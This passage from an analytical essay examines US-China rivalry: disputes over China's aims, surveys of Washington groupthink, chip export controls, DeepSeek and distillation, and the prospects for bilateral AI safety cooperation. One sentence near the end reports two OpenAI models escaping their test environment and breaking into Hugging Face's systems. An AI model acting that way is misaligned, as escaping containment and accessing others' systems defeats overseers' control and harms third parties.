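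The paper drew four critical letters in the same journal. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomed the challenge to conventional wisdom but objected that the data show what China says it wants, which may differ from what it actually wants. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall wrote in the 2026 correspondence that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so counting mentions of "the United States" misses much of the hostility. Doshi charged that the paper's selection of evidence makes it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence, according to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*.

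Kang, Wong and Chan published a reply alongside the letters. They had already conceded in the paper that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric. They argued that Beijing teaches the same messages in primary school, so these are at least what it wants its own people to believe. In *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (2026), they restated their conclusion and insisted that Chinese rhetoric has been clear and consistent. According to the Pekingnology post, a government also suffers politically if it contradicts what it has taught 1.4 billion people.

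That last argument is less persuasive because peace is not the only message. *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*, a Wilson Center study of 1,776 *People's Daily* editorials about America from 2004 to 2023, found that hostile narratives became more aggressive from about 2018. One narrative presents the United States as a dangerous hegemon that seeks to harm China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach* found a similar contrast in January 2026, when Xi was receiving foreign leaders warmly while the *People's Daily* criticised some of their countries at home. If repeating a message at home commits the government to it, the government is also committing itself to seeing the United States as an enemy.

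Both sides rely on Party texts. Pekingnology points out that hawks cannot dismiss peaceful statements as propaganda and then accept every threatening one. But a government has an obvious reason to publish reassurances, sincere or not, and much less reason to announce an ambition that would alarm its neighbours. An internal document that describes such an ambition therefore deserves more weight than a public speech that denies it. Doshi's ranking of sources suits the question better than counting phrases, although it leaves more to the reader's judgement.

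The two sides are closer on China's conduct. Roy says China's claims have grown only modestly, most notably in Bhutan, but that Xi's government enforces the old ones more aggressively because it now can. One passage in the 2026 correspondence makes the same point, that China takes more risks as its capabilities grow, even if its goals are unchanged. Kang and his colleagues accept that China bullies its neighbours and has built outposts in disputed waters. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the term "status quo power" fits a country that uses new strength to enforce old claims. It probably doesn't, at least on Taiwan, since taking the island would overturn the status quo there by any ordinary definition.

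Their evidence weakens the argument, made by Elbridge Colby of the Pentagon, that Taiwan would be a stepping stone to the Philippines or Vietnam. It is much less useful for judging whether China wants to lead the world in technology or break up American alliances, since neither goal requires territory. Minran Liu, who wrote the Pearls and Irritations article, asks both sides what evidence would change their minds. A new Chinese claim to undisputed land would count heavily against the view of Kang and his colleagues. A sustained fall in military pressure on Taiwan while China's forces kept growing would count against the hawks' view.

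### Conviction or conformity in Washington

Kuo and his allies often say that Washington has stopped thinking independently about China. Cerny and Truex investigated this claim in *Under Pressure* (2024). They emailed a survey to 7,841 people at 102 American think tanks and similar organisations between August and October 2023, and 495 completed enough of it to count, a response rate of 6.3 per cent. They also interviewed 55 foreign-policy professionals.

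About 86 per cent of the respondents had an unfavourable opinion of the Chinese government, and the average rating was 33 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They agreed much less on policy. The figures below come from the 273 respondents who answered anonymously, and Cerny and Truex weighted them to correct for a shortage of Republicans.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
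| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| Engagement was a failure in the long run | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| US and allied security is in jeopardy without rapid action to contain China | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan against invasion | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| The US should restrict Chinese students' access to its universities | 17% | 20% | 63% |
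| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78% | 9% | 13% |

The first answer supports Kuo less than it seems to. The question was whether the president should declare a cold war, and someone who believes one is already under way could easily think that announcing it would be foolish. The answers on engagement and students support him more, because they show that positions close to his were common among people who work on foreign policy. One interviewee thought the field agreed on what the problem was but not on what to do about it.

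About 22 per cent of respondents said they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China. Of the 75 who described it, 60 said the pressure was to be more hawkish. Among the quarter of respondents with the least confrontational views, 34 per cent reported pressure, compared with 16 per cent in the most confrontational quarter. In interviews, people spoke of "hawkflation", in which professionals sound tougher than they are. Cerny and Truex found that outright censorship was rare, and that people more often presented moderate advice in the language of threat so that others would listen.

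The survey also included an experiment in which half the respondents had to enter their names and the other half stayed anonymous. If people were hiding moderate views, those who gave their names should have sounded more hawkish. The two groups differed little across the whole sample, but among respondents who reported pressure, the named group was more hawkish by roughly a quarter to half a point on several five-point questions, including whether China was an enemy.

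That second result is suggestive at best, and Cerny and Truex call it exploratory. They asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to give a name could have affected who reported it. Some people also dropped out when asked for their names. The response rate was low, and people who felt strongly about groupthink may have been more likely to answer. The survey is still good evidence that some moderates keep quiet, though the evidence that most hawks are pretending is much weaker.

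Lin and Ralston reached a similar conclusion about consensus from a survey. In December 2022 they asked 1,270 policymakers, think-tank researchers and academics, along with 1,931 members of the public, how threatening the Belt and Road Initiative was. They also tested reactions to reassurances from Beijing, such as debt relief for African countries. They found only weak evidence of a consensus on either the threat or the reassurances. Their survey covers only one Chinese programme, though, and people who disagree about the Belt and Road Initiative could still agree about Taiwan.

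Congress gave a much stronger impression of unity. Gallagher opened the Select Committee's first hearing in 2023 by calling the contest with the Party "an existential struggle over what life will look like in the 21st century". That week Jude Blanchette, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the hearing as a moral panic, meaning a response wildly out of proportion to the danger. Kuo agreed with him in *The United States’ China-centered existential crisis*. Blanchette did not deny that China poses serious challenges, but he worried that politicians who call a threat existential will accept almost any measure against it. He cited proposals to bar all Chinese citizens from buying American land.

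Kuo asked whether Gallagher really believed that the Party threatened the "very continued existence" of the United States. But Gallagher's sentence is about freedom and how people will live, and he could believe it without expecting the country to disappear. Blanchette's criticism of the proposed remedies is stronger than his criticism of the word. Banning land purchases by nationality would punish many people with no connection to the Chinese state and do little about missiles or Taiwan. He also acknowledged that some Democrats on the committee had asked more useful questions, including how to strengthen supply chains and avoid anti-Asian stereotypes.

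### Fear of decline as an explanation

Kuo attributes much American hostility to the pain of losing primacy. Kang and his colleagues make a similar suggestion, citing the Chinese scholar Jia Qingguo's view that talk of a China threat comes largely from Americans' worries about their own country's position. Even if this were true of every hawk, it would not change the number of warheads China has or the content of the documents Doshi cites. Hawks motivated by fear can still be right about the danger, so anyone who wants to refute them has to examine their evidence.

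Hawks use the same tactic. Yu accuses professors at Columbia, Harvard and Johns Hopkins of "nauseating sycophancy" towards Beijing, but that doesn't show that their research is wrong. Domino Theory's *Grading Their Own Wreck* uses the tactic against former officials who argue that America is losing the competition, describing their assessment as a credential for jobs in the next administration, though it could be both self-serving and accurate.

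If career pressure makes experts sound more hawkish than they are, their apparent agreement is weaker evidence that China is dangerous. Cerny and Truex's findings are therefore a reason to give less weight to appeals to what everyone in Washington thinks, though they don't weaken direct evidence such as a satellite photograph of an airfield.

There is also some evidence against the diagnosis itself. For *Obscurity by Design*, Greer (2025) used public debates and more than thirty off-the-record interviews to map Republican thinking on China. He found that whether someone wanted victory over the Party or a stable détente depended less on their view of China than on their view of American power. Optimists about American strength had more ambitious aims, while the most pessimistic thought détente was the best the country could achieve, or wanted to retreat from conflict with China altogether.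 Among these Republicans, fear of decline often led to more modest aims, though it may still explain hostility among the public, since Greer studied a small political elite.

Without his psychological argument, Kuo still has his points about China's lack of missionary zeal, the security dilemma and the harm Americans do to themselves. There is also evidence that China's territorial claims are mostly old and limited. Together these are good arguments against seeking the Party's collapse and against treating every exchange as a security risk. They are much weaker as arguments that the United States could safely do less to deter an attack on Taiwan.

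### Are the hawks in retreat?

In *China Hawks in Retreat?*, a November 2025 conversation with the writer Robert Wright, Kuo described a "vibe shift" that might go as far as what the outline calls a "total eclipse" of the hawks. Lin and Ralston note that other analysts also describe the public as "reversing course" and warming to cooperation. They add that the old consensus was always overstated, so part of the apparent change may be that people now feel freer to voice doubts they already had.

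The hawks have lost influence over the president. Greer noted that Trump invited Xi to his second inauguration and quickly delayed the ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote in 2026 that hawks could no longer claim that Trump was cutting commitments elsewhere to concentrate on China. Since the start of the war with Iran, Trump had been reluctant to criticise Beijing, despite reports that China was helping Iran militarily.

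It does not follow that Washington had come to share Kuo's view. In 2022 and 2023, when the government imposed chip controls and Congress set up the Select Committee, the surveys already showed wide disagreement among experts. Policy was then more hawkish than much expert opinion, and it softened later for other reasons. Doshi argues that Washington began a tariff offensive before dealing with its own vulnerabilities, then backed down twice when Beijing retaliated. On that account, Chinese control of rare earths restrained American policy more than any argument about misunderstanding China did.

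This kind of retreat is easy to reverse. Trump likes to choose between advisers who disagree, and Greer concluded that those who lose one day may win the next. The chip controls are still in force, so a president who wanted a harder line could build on them.

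## Competition and cooperation with China on AI

Kuo worked in the industry that Washington's chip controls now target. From about 2013 to 2016, he worked closely at Baidu with Andrew Ng, a pioneer of machine learning, and watched the company's co-founder, Robin Li, make AI central to its future. He therefore knows how a large Chinese firm adopted AI, but he left before anyone had built the large language models behind today's chatbots.

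### From contempt to panic

Kuo (2020), in *Fear of a red tech planet*, described two beliefs that had made Americans confident they would stay ahead in technology. They thought that the internet would bring down autocracies and that people without political freedom could only copy, not innovate. Joe Biden expressed the second belief to graduating students in 2013 and 2014. Kuo argued that Americans reversed both beliefs around 2016 and began to see technology as a tool of dictators and China as unstoppable in AI and quantum computing. He traced the first reversal to events that had little to do with China: the failure of the Arab Spring, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and Russian interference in the 2016 election.

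He considered the new view as wrong as the old one. His evidence was ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that nearly went out of business when the US government cut off its supply of American components.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost. Kuo reissued the essay through Sinica as *Fear of a Red Tech Planet*, noting that events had made it "very relevant again". That April he lectured at Carnegie Mellon University on why Americans keep being surprised by China (Sinica, 2025). He blamed overconfidence, racial stereotypes and news coverage that explains everything in China by its political system. During the pandemic, he said, American reporters had attributed China's early failures, its later success and its final retreat from zero-Covid all to authoritarian rule.

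Kuo went further that June in an article for the World Economic Forum. *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* (2025) argued that a decade of state planning, technical education and investment had made China's progress all but inevitable, and that people who judged its prospects by its access to Nvidia's chips had "missed the bigger picture". In 2020 he had argued that Americans were overestimating China, citing its dependence on American chips. China became less dependent in those five years, but the change in his argument also suggests that Kuo has no settled view of how much chips matter.

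His account of American surprise has held up well. *America needs to stop getting shocked by Chinese AI* (2026) recounts that when the Chinese start-up Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026, markets wobbled and Bloomberg wrote of a "surprise breakthrough". Even an American Affairs article that treats the competition as existentially important and DeepSeek's technical advances as overstated agrees that many Americans had become complacent.

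### The case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten export controls. He wrote that its releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line ChinaTalk quoted when it interviewed him. He accepted that DeepSeek might now be one of the few companies that can train leading models. But he did not expect cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, because he thought companies, probably including DeepSeek, would spend more and train much more powerful models.

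Amodei also argues that a lead would allow time for safety work. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that good export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to learn to inspect what happens inside AI models before building very powerful ones. This is the best reason for someone worried about AI to support the controls. But the argument holds only if the leading company slows down, and a lead over China doesn't protect Anthropic from competition with OpenAI or Google.

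Anthropic's view of China's aims is close to the hawks'. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that the Communist Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence or comparative advantage" and wants to control the most critical technologies. American AI companies gain when Washington handicaps their Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how hard some executives have promoted the idea of a race. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Anthropic has also lost customers because of its position, since in September 2025 it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

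### Whether controls slow China or spur it

The chip controls of October 2022 covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. A year later Washington also banned the A800 and H800, weaker versions Nvidia had made for Chinese buyers. In his World Economic Forum article, Kuo accepts that the controls significantly widened the gap in computing power in the short term. He argues that they also drove Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip and investors to back Huawei's processors and domestic chip factories. At Carnegie Mellon he said that "the jury is out" on how far the controls had slowed China. He then bet that in ten years they would look like a "feckless policy that forced the frog to leap".

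DeepSeek is Kuo's main example. He cites its claim to have trained R1 for $5.6 million on about 2,000 H800s. According to DeepSeek's technical report, that figure covers only the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, and not earlier research and experiments. Kuo notes that DeepSeek's parent company had stockpiled A100s before the restrictions began. Nvidia could also legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese company could do without good American chips.

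Efficiency does not make up for a shortage of chips either. A developer's effective computing power is roughly the number of its chips multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of its methods. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could use them too. If two companies both double their efficiency, the one with ten times the hardware still has ten times the effective computing power.

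The hardware gap is very large. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2 per cent as much in 2027. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, supports the controls.

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) put it at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from 12–14 months, even though Washington had been tightening the controls. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. These figures are the best evidence for Kuo's view, but popularity partly reflects price, and the lag looks longer against the strongest American systems.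 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in the spring of 2026. That summer, ChinaTalk reported that a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu expected China to match it by the end of the year, while the research group IAPS expected this by February 2027. Those dates imply a lag of about eight to ten months.

Some of China's progress may also come from *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Notes to Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) mention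 that each side has accused the other.

In his lecture, Kuo declined to judge how much DeepSeek had distilled from other models, but in the same passage he mocked Americans who attributed its success to theft for telling themselves "self-soothing stories". He can't fairly do both, because whether they were soothing themselves depends on how much DeepSeek copied. Heavy distillation would weaken his claim that chip export controls produced a burst of original engineering. It would also weaken the case for the controls, since banning chip sales doesn't stop anyone from copying a model's answers.

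Kuo is right that the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to replace American suppliers. Jing Yang of The Information found that DeepSeek had spent much of 2025 adapting its models to Huawei's chips. Yang says in Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China’s AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026) that DeepSeek chose to do this, although many people assumed the government had ordered it. It was also extra work that DeepSeek's American competitors did not have to do.

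The export controls may still have worked. Chinese companies might be further ahead today if they had been able to buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, though no one can observe what would have happened. Kuo's bet is about 2035, so he could be right about Huawei even if Amodei is right that the controls delayed China by a year or two at a critical time. The value of that delay depends on whether the race has an end that one side can reach first.

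### Whether there is a finish line

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the sprint metaphor is wrong. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which eventually change most industries. He argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread these technologies through their whole economies, and that they were not always the countries that invented them. AI seems to be one of these technologies. The China Leadership Monitor cites a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

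In April 2026 Ding spoke at a conference at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, which Kuo (2026) broadcast in *The China Debate We're Not Having*. He contrasted a "diffusion marathon" with a sprint to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Selina Xu, who works on China and AI for the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, doubted on the same panel that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. She said China might not believe that reaching AGI first brings a permanent advantage, or might lack the computing power to try. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, because of their constraints and Beijing's priorities.

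Kuo agrees with Ding that diffusion matters more than invention, but disagrees that China is comparatively weak at it. Ding estimates how widely the relevant skills have spread in each country by counting the institutions with at least one researcher who has published at one of three leading AI conferences. Kuo fairly calls this measure narrow, and claims that China has a "decisive structural advantage". He points to its rapid adoption of mobile payments, high-speed rail and industrial robots, and to the hundreds of language models that companies have registered with the government.

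A count of registered models measures how many products companies offer, but Kuo needs evidence of how many factories and offices use them well. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics separates the race to spread AI at home from the races for the frontier and for foreign markets. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), he discusses why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. If Kuo is right, that isn't very reassuring for Americans, because by Ding's theory a China that excels at diffusion would be a more formidable rival.

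Diffusion also needs chips, because every use of a model takes computing power. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models* (2026) that computing power is a more durable American advantage than model quality. So export controls on chips could still matter over a long competition.

The bigger difficulty for Ding's thesis is that AI can help improve AI far more than electricity could help improve electricity. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from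 AI helping with the research.

Doubling the pace can make a small lead much larger. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind, and the American leader starts working twice as fast while the Chinese company does not. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from six months to eighteen.

That calculation assumes that the follower neither copies the leader nor speeds up, and Chinese companies are trying to do both. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". METR's estimate also covers only one company and tasks with clear goals. Many research tasks lack clear goals, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

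METR's estimate still weakens Kuo's comparison of AI with mobile payments and high-speed rail, where China caught up and then moved ahead. A faster train does little to help engineers design the next one, whereas AI can help develop its successors, so a few months' lead in AI may be worth more than the history of other technologies suggests. That lead could grow, but METR did not identify a point after which a rival could never catch up. Kuo's scepticism about "winning" is therefore still reasonable, as is Ding's point that a country has to put its inventions to use, but neither is a good reason to dismiss the value of a lead in frontier AI.

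### What cooperation is on offer

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people who worry about AI safety. They say America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. The writer Robert Wright calls this kind of appeal "But China!" and told Kuo in June 2026 that it was the talking point most likely to mislead Americans. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that China would keep racing and win "complete BS".

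The claim is Wright's, but Kuo is sympathetic to it. Introducing the interview in *But China!*, Kuo praised Wright's book *The God Test* as one of the best he had read on AI. He posed the question of "whether fear of Beijing is itself the thing most likely to ...". In the Carnegie Mellon lecture, he gave his own view that AI is one of the fields where the world most needs cooperation on standards and safety. He also said that American restrictions had largely convinced China's leaders that the United States wants to keep their country down permanently.

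The third step of the argument in Thompson's article has a gap. China might refuse to slow down alone but agree to if the United States did the same and each could check on the other. Washington would not stop alone either. Showing that America can't slow down requires showing that Beijing would reject or break a mutual agreement, which is harder to establish than its unwillingness to act first.

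Chinese leaders have recently become more open about the dangers of AI. In 2025 Kuo described China as still in its "Star Trek" phase, hopeful about technology, while the West had entered a "Black Mirror" phase. He said you don't hear dystopian warnings from China's leading figures. That was out of date by July 2026, when Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Kuo said he had kept thinking about the phrase ever since. Xi also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members.

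*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further on November 16. It warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, pursues aims that people never intended and endangers humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the starkest warning of existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. This evidence weakens Kuo's claim that China's optimism explains its success, but it supports his case for talking to Beijing.

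The two governments have started to talk about AI. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

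Trump has been at least as reluctant as Xi about formal rules. He told Reuters early that month that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's appeal counts against the claim that Beijing will never discuss limits. However, he risks very little by calling for cooperation, and a government that is behind has an obvious reason to want the country ahead to slow down.

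The two sides may also mean different things by safety. According to the notes to Kuo's July episode, the Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". A promise to make AI *ānquán* could cover preventing a model from escaping human control, an aim American officials can share, but it could also cover stopping the model from criticising the Party, which they cannot support.

Being ahead in AI still wouldn't protect either country from some dangers. At the Johns Hopkins conference, Xu doubted that the United States would be immune if AI caused instability in China. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Schneider, described how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. The two governments could warn each other about incidents like this without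 much trust and without settling who is ahead.

Kuo's case for cooperation holds in this limited form. The record does not support the stronger claim that Washington must drop its chip controls before Beijing will talk, because the talks began while the controls were in force. The controls could still limit how far the talks go. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, and analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new American curbs on the chips could test the détente. Nothing the two presidents have announced restricts how powerful a model either country may build. Such a restriction would require inspections or another way to check compliance, and each government would have to let its main rival learn something about its most valuable technology.
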